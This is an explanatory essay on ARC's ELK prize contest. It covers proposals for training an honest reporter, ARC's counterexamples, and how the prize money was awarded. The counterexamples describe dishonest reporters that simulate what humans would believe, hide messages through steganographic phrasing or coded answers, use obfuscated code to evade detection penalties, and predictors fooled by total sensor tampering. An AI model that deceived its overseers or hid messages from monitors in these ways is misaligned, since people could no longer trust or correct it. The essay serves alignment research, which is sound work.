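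The owner could also ask about sensors that nobody has installed. Developers would install randomly chosen sensors, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then give the model descriptions of sensors that were not installed. But every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. Given a description of a nonexistent one, the model may predict the reading that would appear if someone had typed a false entry into the dataset, which would not reveal what the sensor would have shown. Some tampering might also defeat every possible sensor. ARC imagines tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with replicas. If someone broke an egg, the machines would imitate the sound of the shell and quickly make a yolk.

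Experiments after the event have a similar problem. Another AI might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine to show that the room is empty, but this won't help if the instruments have been tampered with too. The AI could also propose an experiment that does the tampering itself and produces alarming evidence in a vault where nothing was wrong. The builder might reply that exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. ARC's counterexample supposes that an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering and that exposing the result takes *N* steps. If *N* is 10, the AI tampers for 200 steps and the exposure takes 10. If *N* is 200, the AI tampers for 2,100 steps and the exposure takes 200, which is more than the 110 steps needed for a small act of tampering from scratch (*N* = 1), so the badly corrupted vault looks safer than an untouched one by this test.

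The remaining hope was to compare action sequences. If a small change to a covert attack would produce a visible one, people could recognise the covert attack by its similarity to the visible one. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first commits to a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Any change to the sequence then prevents the tampering, so there is no similar visible attack to compare.

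ARC claimed only that these failures were possible and did not estimate how likely they were. It then listed nine features of the world that its counterexamples depended on. Contestants had to handle a case with all nine at once, or argue that some were impossible or inconsistent. Six came from the 2021 report's counterexamples. One of these is that honest translation can be arbitrarily complex while simulating human inference is easy. The other three concern tampering. Some tampering never looks suspicious, later actions may be unable to reveal it, and its early steps may have nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering.

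### Rewarding answers that vary

A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the camera image is the same, so its answers should vary less than a direct translator's. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, such as those whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that first works out which possible worlds a person would consider after seeing the video, and what probability the person would give each. It then picks one of those worlds, using the predictor's state as a random seed (an arbitrary number that starts a sequence of random choices), and answers as if that world were real.

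Suppose a person who sees the diamond on its pedestal would think there is a 95% chance it is safe and a 5% chance someone has stolen it. The reporter then reports a theft in about one episode in twenty. Its answers depend on the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but its theft reports are unrelated to actual thefts. Adding the seed to a human simulator adds little complexity or computation, so a simulator that was simpler and faster than the translator still is. ARC considered this failure covered by its existing list and gave the best proposals in the family only honorable mentions.

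### Penalising reporters that help to predict people

Contestants also hoped to detect a human simulator's model of human reasoning by comparing the reporter with a model known to predict human behaviour. An auxiliary model might read the reporter's activations, the numbers its network computes while answering, and try to predict what a person would do. Other entries measured how much the reporter would have to change to become a good predictor of people, or looked for structural similarities between the reporter and such a predictor. All of these approaches need a way to test how well a model predicts people that is distinct from testing how well it answers questions. One could ask how people would answer when they are uncertain, since such cases are not in the training data, or how uncertain they would say they were.

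The counterexample in ARC's account is an obfuscated human simulator, a version that gives the same answers but whose code is too scrambled for anyone to adapt to another task. The extreme form uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic technique that many researchers consider possible. Others could run the reporter but not make use of its workings. ARC thinks simpler scrambling would defeat each concrete proposal it received. Unscrambling the code could be harder than training a new predictor of human behaviour from scratch, in which case having the reporter would give the auxiliary model no advantage.

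A reader objected that real obfuscation takes an extreme amount of computing resources. A 2017 implementation needed 11.6 gigabytes to obfuscate a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true. ARC replied that obfuscation should increase the resources needed by a constant factor, while the gap between simulating a human and translating honestly can be arbitrarily large. The reader accepted this as enough for a worst-case counterexample but still expected the side trying to interpret the network to win in practice, because the rest of the network has to be able to use its activations.

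One of the 2021 report's penalties discouraged reporters that work with many different predictors. Two contestants wanted to repair it by penalising any reporter that developers could *easily convert* into one that works with many. Obfuscation breaks this repair too, because a scrambled reporter can't be easily converted and so avoids the penalty.

A contestant who did not win an ARC prize described a related entry that deliberately trained a second output to be a human simulator, then penalised the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation. A bad reporter could presumably avoid the penalty by doing unnecessary extra computation.

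### Making the reporter useful to another AI

Random answers vary but are of little use, so the most popular family of proposals rewards a reporter when its answers help an auxiliary AI do a task. Usually, the auxiliary AI tries to guess the predictor's activations. In other versions, it predicts future observations, tampers with sensors, or defends them from tampering. It may see only a few answers, or it may question the reporter without limit.

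The proposal is most plausible if the auxiliary AI has limited computing power. Seeded answers may in principle contain information about the predictor's state, but recovering that information could be very hard. A direct translator gives the auxiliary AI information in a simple form it can use immediately.

ARC first countered with steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A reporter can vary the wording of an answer without changing what the answer means. If it writes ten sentences and has two equivalent ways to phrase each, its choices can encode any of 1,024 messages.

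It can also use questions whose answers people don't know. If there are twenty such yes-or-no questions, each with a 90% chance that the true answer is yes, honest answers carry about 9.4 bits of information in total, because they are fairly predictable. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses the answers as a code can send 20 bits. The auxiliary AI does better with the code than with honest answers, and the two models can easily settle on a convention for reading it.

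ARC thought channels like these are practically always available. Pointing them out required no new pessimistic assumptions about the world, so proposals that failed because of them received only honorable mentions.

Contestants repaired the idea in two main ways. They removed information that was not part of an answer's meaning, for instance by asking only questions with a few possible answers. They also checked the answers against one another, so that a reporter could not invent each one independently. This makes hiding a message much harder, because every false answer has to fit into one coherent account of the world.

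In the harder counterexample, the reporter encodes a message by choosing which of the many possible worlds consistent with people's observations to describe. ARC's simplest example uses events on the dark side of the moon, which hardly affect the answers to any other question. Builders can exclude questions so obviously unrelated to the vault. But wherever tampering has occurred, or seems plausible, the observations leave many facts unsettled, including whether tampering is happening at all. The reporter could then answer "yes" or "no" to the question the owner cares about most because that answer helps encode the message.

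ARC was unsure whether a reporter could always encode messages this way with a practical amount of computation. It had to imagine cases where the encoding was efficient, which it considered a substantive further assumption. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that withstood simple steganography and failed only against the harder kind.

### Requiring continuity

Sam Marks proposed exploiting sudden changes in a reporter's answers. His entry received the largest award listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covers 30 proposals that 25 people submitted before mid-January.

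Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still in it. At the first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, and at each later attempt it takes half as long. At the tenth, it goes up entirely between two frames of the video, so the camera never records it moving. The reporters then answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows:

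| Attempt | Time for screen to go up | Movement visible on video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | About 4 milliseconds | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | About 2 milliseconds | No | No | **Yes** |

Almost nothing in the room changes between the ninth and tenth attempts. The robber does the same things and the diamond ends up in the same place, so a direct translator gives nearly all the same answers about both. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly because a person watching the tenth video could no longer see any trace of the screen and would have no reason to suspect a theft.

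ARC explains the jump mathematically. In this example, a small change in the world makes only a small change in the video, but a human observer reasons in the opposite direction, from the video back to a likely state of the world. The inverse of a continuous function need not be continuous, so two very similar videos can lead a person to very different conclusions.

Marks's family of proposals turns this into a penalty. The developers collect pairs of episodes in which the predictor's internal states are close, and penalise the reporter if its answers about the two episodes are far apart. They can ask mainly about quantities that should change smoothly, such as objects' positions and orientations. If the predictor's states for attempts nine and ten are close, the developers penalise the human simulator but not the direct translator.

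The argument is weak in its use of the word "close", because it depends on distance between states of the world, but the penalty measures distance between the predictor's internal states. ARC's counterexample is a predictor whose internal states represent the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly, even though the new sentence can describe a very different world.

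For such a predictor, "the screen is up and the diamond is in the room" and "the screen is up and the diamond is not in the room" are neighbouring states. A direct translator must answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so it incurs the penalty. A human simulator avoids it by answering "yes" to both, since the film on the screen looks the same in either case. The rule therefore favours the dishonest reporter here, although it favoured the honest one in the screen example.

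A builder could require the predictor to store its knowledge in a more continuous form, such as one where small changes of state always lead to small changes in the video, or where states evolve smoothly over time. It is unclear whether a suitable form always exists. A more basic difficulty is that the world itself can be abrupt. A slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it just clears the top of a ridge or rolls back, which makes a large difference to where it is a few seconds later. ARC had neither received nor found a definition of continuity under which the direct translator is reliably smoother than the human simulator, though someone might still find one.

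### Limiting what the reporter can read

The 2021 report had already proposed penalising reporters for reading the later parts of the predictor's computation. Contestants tried other ways to keep a reporter away from the information that a human simulator needs. Some penalised it for every variable it read. Others added a *reconstructor*, a model that receives the same activations as the reporter and tries to recover the video, and penalised the reporter whenever the reconstructor succeeded.

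How these schemes fail depends on who chooses the activations. If the reporter chooses them, it can look for cases where it needs fewer activations to work out what people will believe than to work out the truth. ARC admitted that this counterexample was "not technically the same" as its older one to the downstream penalty, although the two had the same structure, and was unsure whether such proposals deserved prizes. It seldom had to decide, because most of the proposals had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample.

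The developers could instead choose in advance, for each question, a small set of activations for the reporter to read. This works if the predictor always keeps facts about the pedestal in the same place. But a predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language and add each claim as it infers it, so the location of a given fact would depend on what else had happened. An honest reporter limited to fixed locations could not then find the information about the diamond.

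If the developers choose the activations at random, they can train many reporters on different subsets and hope that some subsets permit honest translation but not human simulation. The breaker assumes that a human simulator needs far fewer activations than a translator. Almost every subset with enough activations for translation could then support simulation too.

### A counterexample that ARC doubted

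Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately a contestant known as P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. Another model produces a summary with enough detail to answer a large set of questions but too little to reconstruct the video. With less information about what the camera showed, the reporter should find it harder to work out what a person would believe, and answering honestly might become its best strategy.

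In ARC's counterexample, the compressor simulates the human. It predicts which combinations of answers a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and how probable the person would find each. It then encodes one combination as briefly as possible, using the shortest codes for the most probable combinations. The resulting summary answers all the questions, including every mistake the person would make, and reveals nothing else about the video. No summary suited to direct translation could be shorter, because this one discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

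ARC was not convinced that such a compressor could run in practice. The most straightforward version has to go through every possible world, and even forty independent yes-or-no questions have about 1.1 trillion combinations of answers. Some settings allow shortcuts, but assuming that one is always available is a further pessimistic assumption. ARC conceded that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

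The remaining dispute is over whether direct translation is the best *practical* way to compress the state. ARC expected the best real compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human simulation in others. The proposal would still fail as a worst-case solution, but this objection is much weaker than the ones to training on easy questions.

### Changing the predictor's mind

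Abram Demski's entry used the reporter to intervene in the predictor's computation. In each round of training, the developers first ask the reporter an ordinary question and get its answer. They then pick a hypothetical, such as "what if the vault door had been open?", and make the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to give the answer that fits the hypothetical. They recompute everything that depends on the changed part, ask the reporter further questions, and have a person judge whether the new answers make sense together.

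If the reporter's answers come from the predictor's representation of the door, changing that representation should have sensible effects elsewhere. A human simulator gets its answer from the camera image, so there is no obvious small change that would have the right consequences.

In ARC's counterexample, the reporter's behavior depends on one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human watching the video. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical and answers as a human imagining the vault with its door open would.

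The smallest change that makes this reporter give the answer that the door was open is a change to the signal, because a realistic change to the predictor's representation of the door would involve many more activations. The training procedure therefore selects the fake intervention. All the later answers are then consistent with each other, because the reporter simulates the same kind of person who will judge them.

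The scheme would be stronger if each answer depended on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. ARC doubts this is possible in general, for the same reason it rejected fixed locations for facts. The reporter also has a lot to do, since it must recognise an intervention, interpret it as a message and simulate a person's reaction to a hypothetical. ARC considered several definitions of an intervention and thought none of them worked.

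### Training a sequence of reporters

Many machine-learning researchers expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because small updates can preserve honesty and a switch to dishonesty would need a large one. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas submitted proposals that apply this idea directly.

The developers train a series of predictors, *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a matching series of reporters, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. They penalise the complexity of the *change* from one reporter to the next instead of that of the final reporter. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer, so *R*₁ has a good chance of being honest. If the predictors are close enough together, updating an honest reporter should always require a smaller change than building a human simulator.

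For example, a human simulator might take 10,000 bits to describe, while adapting the honest translator to the next predictor takes 50. After 1,000 steps the translator could be far more complex than a simulator, but training would never have favoured switching, because adapting the translator took fewer bits at every step.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally new way of predicting. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a mathematical system in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to simple rules. One can predict the grid cell by cell, or by tracking "gliders", patterns that travel across it. There may be no obvious halfway point between these two ways of predicting.

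A predictor could still move gradually from the old mode to the new one by averaging their forecasts and slowly giving the new one more weight. The reporter can't change gradually, because it needs a complete translator for the new mode as soon as that mode has any weight. If the new translator takes 20,000 bits, a 10,000-bit human simulator adds less complexity. Training could then produce a mixed reporter that is honest about knowledge in the old mode and simulates a human for knowledge in the new one.

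A builder might hope that the predictor itself learns to translate between the modes, because it might simulate a busy region in cells and the rest in gliders, and need to convert between them at the boundary. ARC replies that the counterexample already concerns cases in which translation is more complex than either mode. It also seems easy to assume that the predictor gains more accuracy by improving the new mode than by learning to convert, until the new mode replaces the old one.

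A related strategy makes honest reporting useful to the predictor. Partway through its computation, the predictor uses the reporter to describe the situation in human terms, hands the description to another AI that reasons with the human's model, and uses the result to finish its forecast. Human simulation would save the predictor no work, because it would already have done the reasoning it was handing over. But a dishonest description might save even more work than an honest one. The reporter could describe an imaginary room with a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs and whose output decides what happens next. The other AI would do the calculation to work out what happens in the room, and its picture of the room would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

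### Better judges and realistic simulations

Some entries outside the main families proposed training in simulations where the developers know the truth. ARC thought building a wide enough range of realistic simulations would be prohibitively hard, and saw no guarantee that honest reporting inside them would carry over to the real world. Others proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agree with one another, which only helps if some of them are already honest. Another proposal was to reward answers that help *people* predict the video, but this has the opposite of the intended effect. A human simulator has access to the predicted video and describes a world that works as people expect, so its descriptions help people predict the video well.

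A more persistent idea used a series of increasingly careful judges. In a version from the contest's discussion with ARC, a weak judge called H₁ checks the reporter first, and the developers severely punish the reporter if it imitates that judge. Stronger judges follow, with an ordinary human at H₁₀₀. The contestant hoped that a reporter whose imitations kept failing would learn never to deceive anyone. ARC answered that the reporter might instead anticipate the later judges and imitate H₁₀₀ from the start. That would also give perfect results in training, but the reporter would miss anything H₁₀₀ could not detect.

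The contestant objected that the model never sees H₁₀₀'s verdicts, so it cannot learn to imitate them. The respondent asked the contestant to imagine drawing programs at random from a giant barrel and keeping the first that does perfectly in training. If that program happens to simulate H₁₀₀, the proposal has failed. This worst-case standard strongly favours the breaker, because the builder has to show that real training would definitely not find such a program. The respondent accepted that the procedure might well produce honesty in practice, but was sceptical.

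Some entries labelled each training example with the number of the judge who had assessed it, and arranged the data so that a reporter had to reproduce each judge's particular errors. Simulating one good judge would no longer be enough, and the developers could ask for the verdict of a judge far better than any in the data. ARC suspected that the reporter would learn to model the process that produced the dataset. It would then treat a judge's number that this process could never have produced as an accident, and its answer could be useless.

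### Contestants who argued back

Some counterexamples were challenged. One contestant suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can recognise, so that researchers studying its network would find parts corresponding to diamonds and robbers. The reply in ARC's thread was that this would make the predictor uncompetitive, since people may not be able to understand its best concepts. The contestant asked why the same objection didn't rule out every other proposal. If a human simulator is assumed to be the fastest reporter, any method that steers training towards an honest one also sacrifices speed.

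The reply distinguished the predictor from the reporter. ARC wants to leave the predictor's training unchanged, because the predictor does the valuable work. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, a method that doubles the reporter's cost raises it to only 20% of the predictor's. But restricting the predictor's concepts could reduce the performance of the whole system. This answers the objection if reporters are cheap to train, which ARC described as an assumption or a hope.

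Another reader objected to the counterexample to consistency checks, in which the bad reporter uses an intermediate model of the world to find and correct the suspicious patterns that a human checker would notice. If the human's model has size *N*, the intermediate model might have size 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*, so consulting the intermediate model many times still takes relatively little compute. The reader pointed out that such a small model would miss most of what the predictor has learned. It might detect a known attack on computer memory but not a far stranger one, and the direct translator would do better on the stranger attack.

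The respondent replied that training could still favour the bad reporter if it were slightly less consistent, provided it was also faster and simpler. When the reader asked why it would be only slightly less consistent, the respondent said that a predictor 10¹² times larger need not be much better at prediction. A model of size 2*N* probably corrects the largest errors in the human's model. The argument depends on this guess about how knowledge grows with size. When asked about a check that always favoured the direct translator, the respondent suspected that the counterexample would extend to it but was not certain, and said that a workable check of this kind would be exciting.

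After ARC announced the results, a contestant maintained that one of his entries had no known counterexample. It trained a model in the reverse direction, to generate the predictor's internal state *z* from a question *Q* and an answer *A*. To find the answer for a new state, one applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ *P*(*A* | *Q*) × *P*(*z* | *Q*, *A*)

An honest version of this model can go straight from the answer "a diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond. A penalty on computation would discourage a dishonest version, which must first work out all the worlds in which a person would say "a diamond", including those with a faked camera. The contestant also argued that steganography was irrelevant because the model is scored on matching the true distribution of states, so it gains nothing by hiding information in the answers.

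ARC had grouped the entry with the proposals for helping another AI. ARC's researcher first discussed a different submission by the same person, then agreed that this entry looked more promising than the versions that steganography could defeat. He sketched a new counterexample modelled on the one against the downstream penalty, but acknowledged that he had not yet described it formally and that this entry seemed somewhat harder to break.

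## Who was paid, and for what

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the ELK prizes for proposals, although people often remember them as prizes for counterexamples. A contestant won by describing a training strategy that none of the known counterexamples could break. ARC usually had to find the new counterexample that would break it.

### What a submission could earn

In its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center asked for a strategy that handled every counterexample it had described so far. The strategy did not have to solve ELK. It could fail in some new case and still win, as long as the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case" to make it fail. The sums varied with the kind of submission:

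| Submission | Prize offered |
|---|---|
| A proposal that survives every listed counterexample | $5,000 |
| A promising idea that ARC had already considered | Between $5,000 and $50,000 |
| A proposal that comes with a new counterexample, clarifies the problem, or is interesting in some other way | Between $5,000 and $50,000 |
| An idea new to ARC that either seems promising enough or takes a new idea to break | $50,000 |
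| A counterexample without a proposal | None offered |

The prize for a proposal with its own counterexample comes closest to the popular description. ARC let contestants submit a broad, vague idea if they also showed why that whole category of solutions would fail. Otherwise, the proposal had to be precise enough for ARC to see how to implement it. So someone whose real discovery was a counterexample could enter by writing up the approach it defeated, and might earn more than the $5,000 minimum. But no separate payment for a counterexample appears in the rules, the announcement of the first winners or the final results. ARC said some submissions contained counterexamples it hadn't known, but not whether these affected anyone's prize.

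The boundary between the $5,000 and $50,000 prizes was vague. A proposal qualified for the smaller prize if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it, and for the larger if ARC needed a new idea to break it or found it promising enough anyway. Sam Marks's continuity proposal, for example, was hard to classify. ARC broke it by supposing that the predictor represents the world in sentences, which was not one of the nine features on its list. But the rules did mention that ARC sometimes considered predictors that reason from premises, so the new case had a precedent. Marks received $20,000, and ARC did not publish its reasons for the amount.

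Contestants could enter several proposals, but ARC promised only the prize that the best one would have earned alone, though it might pay a little more. They could also email ARC an outline to ask whether it was likely to qualify, and ARC would answer if it had time. Proposals that only penalised a model's behaviour, without looking at its internal structure, had to meet a higher standard. All awards were at ARC's discretion.

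ARC originally planned to judge entries until the end of January 2022 and reserved the right to stop sooner. A reader in the contest's thread pointed out that this made it risky to spend weeks on a proposal. The eventual deadline was February 15.

### The accounts

According to *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center chose 32 of 197 proposals for prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 for honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes came to $250,000, an average of about $7,800. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won $50,000.

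ARC published individual sums only for the first round, which covered 30 proposals from 25 people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists these awards:

| Recipient | Award |
|---|---|
| Sam Marks | $20,000 |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 |
| P, who asked to remain anonymous | $10,000 |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000 |
| Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel | $5,000 |
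| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$70,000** |

ARC announced eight winners but listed only seven different people, perhaps because it counted Hilton twice. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

ARC did not itemise the awards, but the totals imply that at least half of the 32 prizes were smaller than $10,000. No prize was below $5,000, and Marks's was $20,000, so if 17 prizes had been worth $10,000 or more, the total would have been at least $255,000, which is more than ARC spent. Most prizes were therefore much closer to the minimum than to the advertised maximum.

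If each line of the first-round list counts as one prize, 7 of the first 30 proposals won (23%), compared with 25 of the remaining 167 (15%). The average award also fell, from $10,000 to about $7,200, assuming all the honourable mentions came later. Entries may have become weaker, or the better-prepared contestants may have entered early. ARC's standards also differed slightly between the two halves, so the drop can't be used to measure the quality of the entries.

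Outsiders can't match every prize to a person either. ARC's list of winning entries, grouped by family of proposal, has 29 items, two of them Karnofsky's. If he received nothing, at least five prizes are missing from the list. Viteri won $10,000 but isn't on it. The families covered only about 90% of submissions, which may explain some of the gaps.

ARC had also given four retroactive prizes when it announced the contest, for proposals that people had already made:

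| Recipient | Retroactive prize |
|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | $5,000 |
| Ramana Kumar | $3,000 |
| John Maxwell | $2,000 |
| Yonadav Shavit | $1,000 |

These add up to $11,000. They were probably not part of the $274,000, because three of them are below the $5,000 minimum for the 32 later prizes. If they were separate, ARC spent about $285,000 in total on ELK proposals. Maxwell later won a contest prize as well, and so did Kumar, on a team with Victoria Krakovna and Vikrant Varma.

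Rohin Shah is not among the four recipients. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that he had suggested, in a private message, asking about hypothetical sensors, and had included a counterexample. This is the clearest recorded case of an outsider acting as both builder and breaker before the contest, but ARC announced no prize for it and doesn't explain why. Shah may have been ineligible or may have declined, so his absence from the list does not show that ARC thought the counterexample worthless.

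### How the list of counterexamples affected prizes

A proposal's prize depended partly on which counterexamples ARC had already listed. A proposal broken by one of these did not qualify for a full prize, however original it was. If ARC had to add a new pessimistic assumption about the world to break a proposal, the same amount of work could earn $5,000 or more. The honourable mentions, which were not in the original rules, went to some of the best proposals that fell short of this standard.

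Some proposals were for making the reporter useful to another AI. ARC paid at most $1,000 for those in which the reporter could easily hide messages, and at least $5,000 for those that only ARC's subtler counterexample could break. The amount depended on whether ARC considered the assumption behind its counterexample substantive.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could also add to the list during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC reserved the right to describe the idea in a comment, credit its source, and publish a counterexample that every later entry also had to handle. This kept ARC from paying repeatedly for an idea it had publicly broken, and let people who had not yet started see that the idea failed, but it also made prizes depend on timing. For example, if one contestant submitted an idea on January 10 and ARC posted a counterexample on January 12, that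 contestant could receive $5,000, while another who had worked independently and submitted the same idea on January 14 could receive nothing.

The four winners of the retroactive prizes had already helped make the problem harder for later contestants. ARC wrote counterexamples to their proposals and added them to the list that contestants had to handle.

ARC was more generous than the rules required. It gave prizes to many versions of the reporter that helps another AI, not just the first. ARC said in its first-round announcement that it would release summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples only after the February deadline. Later contestants therefore generally didn't have to answer the counterexamples that had broken the early winners, but they couldn't learn from them either. Some probably spent time on approaches that ARC had already broken in private.

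ARC had said from the start that it wasn't trying to reward only ideas that were new to it, so it could defend paying for the same idea many times. A contestant who independently reached a proposal that ARC had considered months before had shown an understanding of the problem. But because some prizes went to new ideas and others to good work on old ones, they are a poor guide to how much each entry added to what ARC knew. Individual amounts are public only for the first round.

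### A quarter of Dalrymple's prize

One winner of a $5,000 retroactive prize suggested that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) transfer 25% of it, or $1,250, to Scott Viteri. In a comment under ARC's first-round announcement, he wrote that he would have been about half as likely to think of his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri, and that he believed ARC had made the transfer. A reply thanks him as "Davidad", David Dalrymple's online name.

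Dalrymple based the figure on the *Shapley value*, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. *Shapley values: an introductory example* explains that no method of assigning credit is mathematically correct, but that this one has several properties most people would want. Each person's share is the average of what they add to the gain when they join, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join.

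Let the collaboration be worth 1 with both people and ½ with Dalrymple alone, because he would have been half as likely to have the idea on his own. Assume that Viteri's comment would have produced nothing without Dalrymple.

| Order of joining | Viteri adds | Dalrymple adds |
|---|---|---|
| Viteri, then Dalrymple | 0 | 1 |
| Dalrymple, then Viteri | ½ | ½ |
| **Average** | **¼** | **¾** |

This gives Viteri the quarter that Dalrymple proposed. A simpler method would credit each person with the value that would have been lost without them, which is half for Viteri and all of it for Dalrymple. Those amounts add up to 150% of the value, so they can't be used directly to divide a prize.

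The result is only as accurate as Dalrymple's estimate of *r*, the chance that he would have had the idea without the comment divided by the chance with it. Viteri's share is (1 − *r*)/2. With *r* at 0.9, Viteri would get 5%, or $250. If the comment had been indispensable, *r* would be zero and he would get half. Dalrymple was guessing about his own thinking, but he had no financial reason to guess low, because a lower *r* meant giving up more of his prize.

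The same calculation could give credit to breakers. Builders often learn from a counterexample what the next proposal has to do, just as Viteri's comment helped Dalrymple reach his proposal. If a contestant could not have produced a proposal without a published counterexample, and the counterexample alone would have produced nothing, each author would get half the credit. ARC's rules had no way to recognise this kind of help from another outsider. Dalrymple's transfer was his own suggestion, and applying the method generally would have meant tracing the influences on 197 proposals and asking people to quantify them.

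Viteri then won $10,000 for a full proposal in the first round. Dalrymple wrote that he was delighted and looked forward to seeing the proposals and counterexamples published so that people could build on one another's ideas.

### The 2018 prize for criticism

Four years before the contest, Christiano had paid for work much closer to counterexamples. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he promised at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to AI safety was "doomed". The approach centred on iterated amplification, which breaks hard tasks into parts small enough for people to judge.

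Entrants had until April 20 to post a link in the comments. They could submit work that was already public. Christiano would pick between one and three favourites, perhaps with help from others, and warned that he made no promise that his decisions would be defensible. Nor was the contest meant to be fair, since he had not explained his ideas clearly enough for outsiders to refute them easily. He awarded exactly $10,000:

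| Winner | Prize | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | $5,000 | An AI may have difficulty learning corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to let people correct it) from small pieces of tasks |
| eric_langlois | $3,000 | Building a secure system from insecure parts may be harder than it looks |
| William_S | $2,000 | A clear account of a design constraint that should make people less optimistic |

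The argument by eric_langlois concerned "security amplification", the hope that many agents who are each easy to manipulate could form a system that is not. In Christiano's design, each agent sees only a little of the input, so a malicious message is less likely to corrupt any of them. But agents who pass small messages can together carry out any computation, much as simple machine instructions can make up any program. An attacker might therefore hide a program in the input and get the system to run it without corrupting a single agent. Limiting what each agent sees could even make the attack harder to detect, a point that eric_langlois credited to William Saunders.

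Christiano wanted critics to describe a problem, try the natural fixes, and show that they systematically fail, rather than list possible problems, since he already knew of plenty. He later asked something similar of a breaker looking for one counterexample to a whole class of algorithms. He was also happy to accept strange assumptions, since he hoped for an approach that would work even under extremely pessimistic ones.

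A commenter asked how anyone could show that a problem has no solution, especially when nobody had defined the problem formally. Christiano replied that he meant an informal argument that people won't find a way around it. He said a mathematical proof alone would probably not convince him, because someone could always formalize the problem differently. He gave examples of earlier criticisms that had changed his mind, none of which used difficult mathematics.

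He found the exercise useful for clarifying his own thinking and showing him where he had communicated badly. That is a modest result for a prize offered for evidence of doom, and he described William_S's contribution as clarification rather than a new observation. He did not report how many criticisms he received, so we can't tell from this prize how many good ones a larger sum would have attracted.

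In the same year, Christiano also funded a separate prize for general alignment research. *Announcement*, by Mowshowitz and Slepnev, reported that the prize's fourth round attracted 10 entries between July 15 and December 31, 2018, four of which shared $20,000. Alexander Turner won $7,500 for a way of penalising an AI's impact on the world, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant won the same for their *Embedded Agency* sequence. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai received $2,500 each. Most of the winning work was constructive, though one of Dai's posts described neglected problems. Dai thus received Christiano's money both for criticising Christiano's approach and for more general work on alignment.

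### Whether to pay builders or breakers

ARC had good reasons to pay builders in 2022. It could already describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of, but it believed it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies, so it needed more of them. Breaking a precisely stated proposal is also easier than building one, because the breaker needs only one plausible case where it fails, while the builder must handle every plausible case. ARC placed the burden of proof on the builder, so a prize for every successful break could have become expensive quickly.

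Prizes for breaks would also have been easy to exploit. A contestant could have written a weak proposal, broken it, and asked for payment. In its guidance, ARC reduced this risk by asking anyone who submitted a vague idea with a counterexample to show why the whole category fails. Christiano's 2018 rules similarly required critics to address the obvious repairs to a proposal.

The teaching aim is also a reason to reward building rather than breaking. A contestant who must satisfy all nine features on ARC's list has to learn why the earlier strategies failed, whereas a breaker can attack one proposal without knowing much about the others. A full proposal also gives ARC more to judge a person by, which mattered if the contest existed mostly to find potential employees, as Karnofsky claimed in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*.

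But breaking takes little effort mainly when the target is a single proposal. Finding a counterexample that defeats a large family of proposals and all its natural repairs is much harder. ARC's subtler argument about hidden messages applied to the family that contained more than half of the listed winning entries. ARC was unsure whether a reporter could always hide such messages with a practical amount of computation. An outsider who settled that question either way might have contributed more than one who submitted another version of the proposal. Outsiders had little chance to try during the contest, because ARC planned to keep the counterexamples private until after the deadline.

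ARC's roles also conflicted. ARC looked for the counterexample, decided whether it was new, and paid more if it was. Nothing in the record suggests that ARC abused this position, and its payments for many versions of one idea suggest the opposite. Still, a contestant whose entry ARC countered with an old counterexample had to trust ARC's judgement that the counterexample applied. Paid outside breakers could have checked that judgement, or found that ARC had missed a simpler failure in a winning entry.

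The 2018 contest also had a more established target. Iterated amplification was a live research programme that many people favoured, so a fatal objection could have saved them years of work. No ELK proposal had comparable support at the start of 2022, so breaking one more would have changed few people's plans, and it made sense to pay for new proposals first. The case for paying breakers became stronger once the contest had produced proposals that ARC could not confidently defeat. The compression proposals were an obvious target, since ARC's only counterexample to them might require too much computation to work.

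## Whether the prizes brought in new researchers

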